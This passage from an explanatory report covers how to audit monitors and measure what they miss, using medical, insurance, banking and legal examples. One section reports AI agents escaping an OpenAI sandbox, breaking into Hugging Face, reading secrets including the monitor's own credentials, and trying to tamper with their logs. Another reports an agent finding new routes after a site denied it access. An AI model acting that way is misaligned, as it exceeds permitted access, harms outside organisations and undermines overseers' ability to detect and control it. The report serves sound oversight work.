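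The physicians often disagreed. Two physicians judging the same alerts agreed on 59% to 80% of them, depending on the pair. When three people vote yes or no, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so these figures imply that the vote was split on roughly 45% of the alerts. A different panel could have reached a different verdict on many of those. The physicians also knew what the software had recommended, which may have influenced their answers.

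The 55% is an estimate of precision, but a hospital would probably get a different precision in daily use. The researchers deliberately chose more high-scoring alerts, and they preferred patients with several alerts to save reading time. They also used old records, so the alerts did not interrupt anyone at work. Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of the alerts from various drug-safety systems, which makes a 45% rate of useless alerts look good. But this comparison treats every dismissed alert as false, and busy doctors dismiss some good alerts too.

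The study cannot provide recall for either side, because the physicians judged only the alerts and did not search the 100 records for errors themselves. This leads to the verification bias described earlier. The study also doesn't show how many of the 121 useful alerts the physicians would have thought of without the software.

### Language models and experts looking for the same faults

Another study, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to find faults in benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to measure the ability of AI systems. The study started from faults that experts had found on their own. BenchGuard gives a language model each task's written instructions, reference solution, computing environment, and the program or model that scores the answers, then asks it to find errors and contradictions.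 It is therefore a language-model reviewer, not a monitor that applies a threshold to a measured quantity.

The main comparison used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark of data analysis in biology. Experts had reviewed the tasks independently of BenchGuard and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate faults, then counted how many of these faults five language models also found.

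| Findings counted | Expert-found faults matched exactly, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 |
| Any of the five models | 20 |
| At least two models | 15 |
| At least three models | 11 |

Pooling the findings of all five models gave the highest recall, but also a long list to check. The models reported 383 findings on 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 111 of these at least partly matched a fault that the experts had found. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged 24 to be strong evidence of a fault. Removing duplicates reduced these 24 to five possible faults. The other 248 findings, about two-thirds of the total, were mostly minor, debatable or already dealt with elsewhere. Sorting still took less than an hour, and the audit cost under $15.

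The experts had passed over all five possible faults, which nobody has yet confirmed. In one task, the reference solution leaves out, without explanation, two biological samples that the instructions do not mention. All five models flagged this. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author knew of a good scientific reason for removing the samples, and so did not notice that other people would not know it. Another question asks about a jackdaw, although the expected answer seems to concern a zebra finch.

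The experts also caught an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio", which none of the models identified even partly. Some of the faults that the models only partly identified depended on conventions in the field.

If all five possible faults are real, there are 29 known faults, of which the experts found 24 and the pooled models found 25. The two did about equally well on that count, but both shares overestimate recall because they leave out any fault that neither side found. The models' score also depends on what counts as an exact match, which a language model decided. When Tu and colleagues used two other models as judges, the number of matches fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other. Four of the paper's authors work at Phylo, the company that published the expert-revised tasks, so the study was not completely independent.

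The paper's other main test gives firmer evidence that experts overlook faults. ScienceAgentBench contains 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine specialists had checked in several rounds. BenchGuard helped find 12 faults that these checks had missed, and the creators later confirmed them. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one in the reference solution. In another, the instructions asked for molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring program looked for drug names. The list of 12 came from the audit itself, so it can't be used to work out what share of the benchmark's faults BenchGuard found.

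Benchmarks are also much easier to audit than deployed models. Their tasks do not change from day to day, and contradictory statements are often in the same set of files. A similar tool could probably find the insurer's incorrect appeal deadline if it had both the refusal letter and the policy. It could not take the court ruling on blocked drains into account unless somebody gave it the ruling, and it could not detect a rise in refusals from 12% to 12.6% by reading one claim at a time.

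## What do audit logs show, and what do they leave out?

Researchers had to set up most of the comparisons above. An operator can learn some of the same things from its own audit log, provided the log already holds the right fields when somebody asks the question. Few of them can be filled in afterwards. For the burst-pipe claim, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
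|---|---|---|
| Input | Policy type, £2,400, description of the damage, earlier claims | What information did the model have? |
| Output | Decline | What did the customer receive? |
| Model version | 4.2 | Did the faults begin with an update? |
| Score | Confidence of 0.62 | How close was the case to the limit? |
| Threshold in force | Flag refusals below 0.65 | Why did the software flag this case? |
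| Alert | Raised 3 March, 09:14 | Did the monitor notice, and when? |
| Reviewer | Handler 17 | Do some people overrule more alerts than others? |
| Reviewer's decision | Refusal reversed, because the policy covers the damage | Did the reviewer think the alert was right? |
| Times | Decided 3 March, 09:14; opened 5 March, 14:30; reversed 14:41 | How long did each step take? |

The threshold is easy to forget because it is stored in the monitor's settings rather than in the claim. If an engineer raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 halfway through the month, two identical refusals with a confidence of 0.62, one before the change and one after, would have been treated differently, and nobody could explain why from the scores alone.

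An investigator can also use these fields to work out where the checking failed. The Indian Express lists weaknesses that METR, an AI safety research organisation, found in a monitor that reads each action an AI agent proposes. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or get past a human reviewer who wrongly clears it. An action that never reached the monitor has no score in the log. One that a reviewer wrongly cleared has an alert followed by a decision to allow it. The other two failures both leave a score on the safe side of the threshold, so somebody has to read the case to tell them apart.

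### Delays and alternative thresholds

The two most important delays are the delay to detection, from the start of a fault to the first alert or human report, and the delay to response, from that alert or report until somebody acts. For the burst-pipe claim, detection took almost no time and response took about 53 hours.

Detection delay is harder to calculate for a fault that affects many cases, because the log records the alert but not the cause. When the web form starts sending pence instead of pounds, an engineer can find when the fault began by looking back through the inputs for the first claim that is a hundred times too large. After the court ruling on blocked drains, the inputs look the same as before, so the engineer has to get the start date from the court.

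An operator can also use old scores to estimate the effect of a different threshold. Suppose the insurer considers flagging every refusal with a confidence below 0.70, and the log shows that this would have flagged 2,500 decisions last month instead of 1,000. At ten minutes a file, reviewers would spend 250 more hours a month reading. The log cannot show how many of the extra 1,500 decisions were faulty, because nobody read them. If the insurer had saved storage by keeping scores for flagged cases alone, it could only test thresholds that flag fewer decisions.

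### Two explanations for one override rate

Many operators also track how often reviewers overrule the monitor. Here the override rate is the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss, so that the model's decision stands. A high rate looks like a complaint about the alerts, but careless reviewers can produce exactly the same figure:

| | Alerts that were right | Rightly dismissed | Wrongly dismissed | Override rate |
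|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alerts, careful handlers | 300 of 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Good alerts, careless handlers | 800 of 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 70% |

If p is the monitor's precision, s the share of correct alerts that reviewers accept, and c the share of false alarms that they dismiss, then

override rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

The log supplies the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. An insurer that assumed the alerts were to blame would tighten the threshold. In the case shown in the second row, that would remove good alerts and leave the careless handlers in place.

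To find out which row applies, the insurer could ask a senior handler to reread 50 of the dismissed files without seeing the earlier verdicts. A senior handler who judges correctly would find no faulty files in the first case and about 36 in the second. The log also holds clues that take less work to check. If the software assigns files to handlers at random, their override rates should be similar, so a handler who dismisses 90% of alerts while colleagues dismiss 60% probably applies a different standard. Very short reading times are also suspicious, although an expert may just be fast. Neither clue helps if all the handlers are equally careless.

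A low override rate is no easier to interpret, since reviewers with automation bias also seldom overrule the software.

### How OpenAI detected the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them got out and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These were internal tests without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, so they are weak evidence about monitoring of deployed models in general. But OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the alerts and responses, some of them to the minute, and the main steps in detection were these:

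| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts were not aware of the messages or their significance |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a service had failed under the agents' activity | Staff found a serious compromise, rebuilt the service, and resumed testing on 7 July |
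| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

People at OpenAI noticed the behaviour about a month before its software raised an alert, and the alert came two weeks before the break-in. Both methods detected a real problem. The failure came afterwards, when the people who saw the problem did not stop the tests or did not reach those who could.

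In the June decision, the responders confirmed that the activity was real but judged it acceptable in a test of this kind. A log that offers only "confirmed" and "dismissed" can't record both judgments. It needs to record at least whether the alert was right and, separately, whether the reviewer decided to act on it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

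The detection delay depends on which event it is measured from. Agents first reached the internet through the sandbox on 26 May, 54 days before the alert of 19 July. They did so again after the rebuild, at 00:06 on 8 July, eleven and a half days before the alert. The first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server came at 16:07 on 11 July, just under eight days before the alert. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, working from press reports before the full timeline came out, counted roughly ten days from the escape to when OpenAI attributed the activity to its own tests. An operator could honestly report any of these figures, so a published delay means little unless the starting event is also given.

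The agents' activity on OpenAI's own network set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, so even this alert did not concern the break-in. Without that activity, the company might have taken longer to discover its involvement.

The delay between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests was much shorter, at five hours and 34 minutes. In that time, agents still read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store on OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

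### What Hugging Face could and could not learn from its own log

Hugging Face had found the intrusion without help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted through its security data, and a combination of signals exposed the break-in. Other language models then analyzed a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and reconstructed the order of events, the credentials affected and the real damage. At ten seconds an action, one person would have needed about 47 hours to read the log. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.

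After the break-in, which took place over a weekend, the company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face could not tell from its detailed log who was responsible. When it published its account on 16 July, it knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents but not which model ran them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company's log was enough by itself, and they learned who was responsible only when they compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

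Lowenstein Sandler lists questions that regulators, insurers and courts are likely to ask after such an incident, including which system took the action, under whose authority, and with what permissions. The insurer's log can omit these details as long as one model makes one kind of decision. An operator of agents needs to log the identity and credentials behind each action, and needs a way to tell an agent's actions from an employee's.

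### Replaying the incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes an expanded, layered monitoring system that a later section covers. OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity from July with this system switched on. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have intervened well before the agents reached outside services.

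Before the incident, OpenAI already had language models that read other models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. If the replay shows that a similar monitor can recognise the behaviour, then an important part of the July failure was a gap in coverage, which an operator can fix with existing tools.

It is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle the next incident. In August OpenAI said it had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. The October system probably inherited those improvements, in which case it was checking for behaviour that its designers had already studied. Similarly, the checks that Anthropic built after its 2025 bugs did not prevent the different faults of 2026.

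Even without this advantage, one incident would be weak evidence. A monitor that catches only half of such incidents would still pass a single-incident test half the time.

A recording of a known incident also contains little of the ordinary activity that produces false alarms. Software that flagged every agent would have done better on the replay, because it would not have taken 30 minutes to raise an alert. The July recording could look the same whether the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 or one in a million. If OpenAI ran a million harmless sessions a month, the higher rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, or about 33 a day. Finding the true rate would require running the monitor with the same settings on normal work.

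The replay measured when an alert would have gone out, but the claim that staff would have acted on it in time is OpenAI's judgement. On 27 June, staff received a real alert with 14 days to spare and let the run continue. The new 30-minute rule makes a repeat less likely, but the replay cannot show whether tired staff would follow it on a night with several false alarms.

It is also unclear which event OpenAI's 30-hour figure starts from. According to the technical report, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after the agents reached the internet would have come about 76 hours before the breach, so the figure probably starts from a later event, perhaps on 9 or 10 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation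 has appeared.

A live case from September is better evidence because nobody knew the answer in advance and it includes a human response. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, OpenAI had every reason to watch for escapes to the internet after July, and its account would not include any that the monitors missed.

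### Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

In the Hugging Face case, investigators knew where to look because of alerts and a public disclosure. Checking old logs for incidents that nobody noticed is a much larger job.

OpenAI has been searching its data since it emerged that its agents had entered other organisations' systems. One incident it has disclosed since 23 September involved the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had the harmless task of summarising published figures on medical spending, but when the site denied it access one way, it tried another. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data, partly with AI, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity.

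The Medicare case is a reason to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Software can search old records for refusals followed by new routes only if the logs include the refusals. An operator who knows the pattern can run that search with little effort. Finding patterns nobody has thought of takes more work, because it requires something closer to reading everything.

A clean result covers only what the operator looked for. If an operator searches its logs for five known kinds of misconduct and finds none, the logs may still contain evidence of a sixth, but that evidence is of no use until someone reads or searches for it.

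### When the log itself fails

All of this assumes the log is complete. From November 2025 to February 2026, some of OpenAI's business customers had logs that were missing events, with no warning.

These audit logs record administrative changes to a customer's account on OpenAI's developer platform, such as who created an access key or added a user, but not what the models answered. According to OpenAI, the outage began in November 2025, when engineers split one large service into several smaller ones and failed to set a configuration value in one of them. From then on, that service discarded the log events it should have published.

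OpenAI's alerts did not catch the problem promptly because an unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of the log system, and there was no alert for a drop in the number of events. After customers reported the problem, OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix two hours and 17 minutes later. The problem had taken between 81 and 110 days to detect, depending on when in November it began.

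The outage affected 18 types of event. OpenAI set out to reconstruct many of the entries from other databases, but it could not recover the field that identifies who made each change, including the person's account and internet address. For several types of event, it could rebuild only the latest update. If somebody had changed a user's permissions three times in January, the restored log might show only the last change, without a name. A customer investigating a stolen key over that period could not use the restored entries to identify who made the changes.

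OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type. This helps, but ordinary daily variation can still hide a small loss. Comparing the log with a separate record of the same events is a better check because it doesn't need a threshold. If the insurer's claims system has 100,000 decisions for the month and the log has 98,000, the log is missing 2,000 entries.

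AI agents may also alter their own logs. Chetan Arora, the Monash University lecturer quoted earlier, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their activity records. OpenAI also reports such attempts, aimed mostly at the software that graded the tests, but says that none of those it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is compatible with Arora's figure, which counts attempts whether or not they succeeded. But an agent that had removed its traces would also be harder to observe. The usual protection is to write the log to a system where the agent can at most add entries, not edit them.

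### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles set out the requirements.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

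For most systems, Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but does not list the fields they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not explicitly require the log to include the match threshold in use, although an operator could hardly explain an alert without it.

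These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

These requirements probably would not apply to the invented insurer, because the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for burst pipes. If the insurer adopted the six-month minimum anyway and a customer won in court a year after a refusal, the insurer might have no record of the model's score, the threshold or the handler who let the refusal stand.

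## How can a sample of unflagged cases reveal what the monitor missed?

Each month the monitor leaves 99,000 decisions unflagged and nobody reads them, so the log will never show which are faulty, however long the insurer keeps it. To find out how many are faulty, the insurer needs people to read some of those files, and how it chooses them determines whether it can learn anything about the rest.

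### How verification bias inflates recall

Medical researchers met this problem long before anyone monitored machine learning models. A biopsy may be the only way to confirm a diagnosis, but doctors seldom order one for a patient whose blood test was normal. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error, verification bias, in 1983 and worked out a correction.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, illustrates the error with an invented test for a disease that 100 out of 1,000 people have. The test catches 80 of the 100. Doctors then check everybody who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative, so they find two of the 20 people whom the test missed. Among the people they checked, the test appears to have caught 80 out of 82, or 98%, when its true recall is 80%. (Medical papers call recall "sensitivity".)

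The insurer could make a worse mistake in the same way by pooling the flagged and unflagged files it reviewed. Suppose its handlers read all 1,000 flagged decisions and 500 of the unflagged ones, and find 300 faults in the first group and two in the second. Pooling the files would make it seem that the monitor had caught 300 of 302 faults, or 99%.

Precision is unaffected, because the handlers read every flagged decision. The pooled figure for recall is wrong because it counts each flagged decision once but leaves out 98,500 of the unflagged ones. Begg and Greenes's correction restores each group to its full size:

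recall = (flagged cases × share faulty) / (flagged cases × share faulty + unflagged cases × share faulty)

For the insurer, this is 300 / (300 + 99,000 × 2/500), or 43%.

The correction can change the estimate substantially. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients with chest pain. All of them had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain, but doctors checked only 78 for coronary artery disease with the more invasive reference test. They checked 62.5% of the patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, the scan had detected 74% of the cases of disease, but the corrected estimate is 24%.

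The 24% may be wrong too, because it treats the 28 checked patients with negative scans as typical of all 407 patients with negative scans. If the doctors chose those 28 because something else about them was worrying, disease was probably more common among them than among the rest, and the true recall was higher than 24%. If we assume nothing about the unchecked patients, the true recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

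Researchers often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a survey of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

The insurer can avoid the doubt about the 28 patients by using a random number generator to choose the files. A handler who picks files that look suspicious may find more faults, but can't use them to estimate how many faults are in the other 98,500.

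### What 500 files can establish

In the random audit, the handlers find two faults in 500 files. That rate of 0.4% would imply 396 missed faults among the 99,000 unflagged decisions. The estimate is close to the true 400 by luck, but the insurer can't know that. Another 500 files might easily have contained no faults, or five.

The exact 95% interval for a proportion allows for this. If a sample of 500 cases contains two faults, the upper end of the interval is the fault rate at which a sample that size would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

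| | Fault rate in unflagged decisions | Missed faults | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.048% | 48 | 86% |
| Best estimate | 0.4% | 396 | 43% |
| Upper end | 1.44% | 1,423 | 17% |

After 83 hours of reading, at ten minutes a file, the insurer knows only that recall is probably between 17% and 86%. That would rule out the possibility, which the flagged cases alone left open, that the monitor missed 4,000 faults and had a recall of 7%. But the range is too wide to show whether this month's monitor was better than last month's.

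The recall estimate depends heavily on the two files in which the handlers found faults. If they had found one fault, the estimate would have been 60%, and if they had found three, it would have been 34%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example with 500 patients, where finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They argue that a robust method's estimate should not change this much because of a single patient.

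Cronin and Vickers recommend looking at how many misses the reviewers found, which matters more than the share of cases they checked. In a published heart study with 32 known misses, seven fewer misses would have raised the corrected recall only from 65% to 68%. The insurer would need to read about 5,000 unflagged files to find 20 faults. The interval for recall would then be 33% to 55%, which is usable, but the audit would take more than 800 hours. If the fault rate is fairly steady, the insurer could spread the reading over ten months and pool the results.

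### When the sample contains no faults

If an audit finds no missed cases, the formula gives a recall of 100%, which is easy to misread. Cronin and Vickers found a study of 435 women that reported 100% recall for a self-administered test for cervical cancer. One missed case among the women whom doctors checked would have cut that figure to 70%.

If a random sample of n unflagged cases contains no faults, the fault rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because, if a fraction p of cases is faulty, the chance that n random cases contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise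 using it for samples of more than 30.

With no faults in 500 files, the insurer's upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. That is 594 missed faults, so recall could be as low as 34%. Such a result would not even be unusual, as an audit of 500 files has a 13% chance of finding nothing when the monitor has missed 400 faults. (The rule gives a one-sided limit. For a two-sided interval like the one in the table, the 3 becomes about 3.7.)

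### When the reviewer is wrong

The example so far assumes that the handlers judge every file correctly. Suppose instead that they catch every faulty decision but also call 1% of sound ones faulty, which would be an excellent record for most people. In a sample with two faulty files and 498 sound ones, they would report the two real faults and about five false ones. Scaling up those seven findings to all the unflagged files gives an estimate of 1,386 missed faults, when the true number is 400, and the estimate of recall falls from 43% to 18%.

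Missed faults distort the estimate less than false alarms do, because the sample has about 250 fault-free files for every faulty one. A handler who missed 30% of faults but never raised a false alarm would give an average estimate of 280.

If the insurer knows how often its handlers err, it can correct for this. The observed share of "faulty" verdicts is a mixture of real faults that the handlers caught and sound files that they misjudged, and solving for the real share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

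true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of faulty files that the handlers call faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound files they call faulty. The insurer gets (1.4% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or 0.404%, which brings the estimate back to 400.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain when the formula fails. If reviewers are equally likely to call sound and faulty files faulty, their verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also return impossible values. If the insurer's handlers reported four faults instead of seven, the observed rate of 0.8% would be below the false-alarm rate, and the corrected number of missed faults would be about −200. With error rates like these, roughly one audit in six would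 give a negative number.

Even a possible answer may be imprecise, because the correction removes the bias but leaves the random variation that the false alarms added. For the insurer, the standard error of the estimate is about 280 missed faults with perfect handlers and about 525 after the correction, assuming the insurer knows the error rates exactly.

The sample probably won't reveal how many faults the monitor missed, because the estimate depends heavily on how often the handlers find fault with sound files. If that false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the seven findings imply about 900 missed faults, and if it is 1.4%, they imply none. The insurer could measure the rate by giving its handlers 200 files known to be sound, but if they misjudged two of them, the 95% interval would run from 0.1% to 3.6%. Edwards and colleagues give a real example. In an East African health survey, 5.3% of the pregnant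 participants who took a rapid HIV test were positive, and correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

The error rates also have to come from similar cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a factory that makes refrigerator compressors. Software analyses each unit's vibration and raises an alert if it seems abnormal. The factory's one reviewer listened to recordings of 1,161 units, including 200 that had raised no alert. The reviewer could not decide on five of those 200, and 26 of the other 195 (13.3%) seemed to be faulty or to need a retest. The share was 13.8% among units that the software rated as medium risk, so these units appeared hardly more likely to have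 a problem than units with no alert. The factory could not have discovered this without checking a sample of units that had passed.

Feng and colleagues then tested the reviewer with 50 recordings, half of them from units with planted faults. The reviewer reached a decision on 40, catching 19 of 21 faulty units but wrongly rejecting 11 of 19 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 58%. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult recordings. A 58% rate would have implied a negative number of faults among the units without alerts, so they assumed a rate between 5% and 10% instead. This reduced the estimated share of units without alerts that needed attention from an uncorrected 13.3% to between 4% and 10%. But the assumed range is a judgement, and at a false-alarm rate of 13.3% the corrected figure would be zero.

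The insurer could copy the planted faults, using files of ordinary difficulty and mixing them into the audit pile so that the handlers don't know which ones are tests. There is also a cheaper precaution against false alarms. A senior handler could reread the seven files that the first handler called faulty, which would take 70 minutes. This needs no error rates, though it does need a second reader who is better than the first, and it does nothing about faults that the first reader passed over. (The next section considers what to do when no reviewer is good enough to settle the matter.)

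### Reading more where faults are likelier

With a simple random sample, handlers spend most of their time on files that are almost certainly fine. The insurer's monitor flags only refusals, which make up about 12,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions, so the 99,000 unflagged decisions consist of about 11,000 refusals and 88,000 payments. If the insurer suspects that faults are more common among the refusals, it can sample a larger share of them than of the payments, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

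The correction is to weight each file by the number of decisions it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Alonzo describes this as inverse probability weighting. Suppose the insurer doubles its audit to 1,000 files, half from each group:

| Unflagged decisions | Total | Read | Weight | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 11,000 | 500 | 22 | 11 | 242 |
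| Payments | 88,000 | 500 | 176 | 1 | 176 |
| Both | 99,000 | 1,000 | | 12 | 418 |

Estimated recall is 300 / 718, or 42%. Without the weights, 12 faults in 1,000 files would scale up to 1,188, because the sample contains far more refusals than a random sample would.

Splitting the sample in this way makes the estimate of recall only slightly more precise. If the true numbers are 250 faulty refusals and 150 faulty payments, it reduces the standard error by only about a tenth. The estimate still depends heavily on the single faulty payment the handlers found, which counts as much as eight faulty refusals. If they had found no faulty payments, the estimate would have been 55%, and if they had found two, 34%. The split did help the handlers find 12 faults, where a simple random sample of 1,000 would have turned up about four, so they have more examples to learn from and more wrong decisions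 to correct.

The insurer could divide the refusals further and read more of those just above its confidence limit of 0.65, which would be the best way to find out whether to raise the limit. However, every group must keep some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for a group from which nobody read any cases. For example, if the insurer dropped payments from the audit, it would be unlikely to learn about the invalid claims it paid.

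Auditing only when some statistic looks odd saves reviewers' time, but it is equally risky. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDemon*, compared this policy with checking a batch of cases at regular intervals. They assumed that the data can change only gradually, and scored each policy by adding the cost of expert judgements to the error in the estimate of the model's accuracy. With regular checks, the worst possible total shrinks towards zero as the change becomes slower. When experts check only after a drift statistic crosses its threshold, the worst possible total doesn't shrink, because accuracy can decline without moving the statistic, and then nobody checks.

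Their own method starts with regular checks and lengthens the gap between them only if the drift statistic has predicted changes in accuracy well. In the worst case it does about as well as regular checking, and the proof shows that no method can do much better.

### Below the line at U.S. Bank

Banks have sampled unflagged cases for years. Their software flags transactions that might involve money laundering, and investigators decide which to report to the government. In below-the-line testing, the investigators also review some transactions that fell just short of the threshold for flagging. If many of these deserve a report, the threshold is too high.

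U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, sampled unflagged cases from at least 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, the bank had capped its alerts to match its staffing, which was between 25 and 30 investigators for much of the period. By October 2009, it had tested 47 items that lay less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them (36%) led to a report. (An internal memo incorrectly gives the figure as 26%.) The sample was small, but the 95% interval runs from about a quarter to a half, which was ample evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place.

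Later tests had worse results. In November 2011, an employee said that between 30% and 80% of the tested items had led to reports over the previous year, depending on the software's rule. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, gives an average of 50%. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to read the extra alerts, so it stopped the testing instead in April 2012.

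According to the minutes, the reason was that most of these customers would cross the threshold later anyway. The employee who made this argument admitted that fewer than half had done so in a small sample. The bank later reviewed its records, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because alerts were suppressed. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million for this and other violations.

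The test at U.S. Bank found suspicious transactions that the monitor had missed, but managers ignored the result. The test could not have measured recall, because the bank sampled only transactions just below the threshold. If half of those deserved a report, the share further down could have been 5% or practically zero. Any sample of the monitor's own records would also have left out transactions that never reached the monitor. For five years, the bank let non-customers send money through a transfer company at its branches without passing those transfers to the monitoring software. The later review found over $12 million of unreported suspicious transfers of this kind in six months.

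### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers use a version that samples from the whole unflagged pile. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software sorts the documents, and lawyers then run an elusion test by reading a random sample of those it marked irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

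A low elusion rate can hide low recall. The insurer's equivalent rate is 0.4%, and a lawyer with the same rate could truthfully report that 99.6% of the discarded documents were rightly discarded. But if the software had found only 300 relevant documents and discarded 99,000 documents, about 400 of them relevant, its recall would be 43%. The elusion rate means little until somebody multiplies it by the number of discarded documents and compares the result with the number of relevant documents found.

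### X-rays that no radiologist has read

In radiology, the random audit is still a proposal. Some software can identify normal chest X-rays and report them without a radiologist, and one product has European approval for this. UK law currently forbids it because a person has to sign every report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses what would have to change, including how hospitals would notice mistakes. Radiologists now check one another by comparing reports on the same image, but they can't do this if no radiologist has reported it. Hospitals also can't count on staff to report errors that are discovered later, since reporting rates for medical devices are low. The paper therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal.

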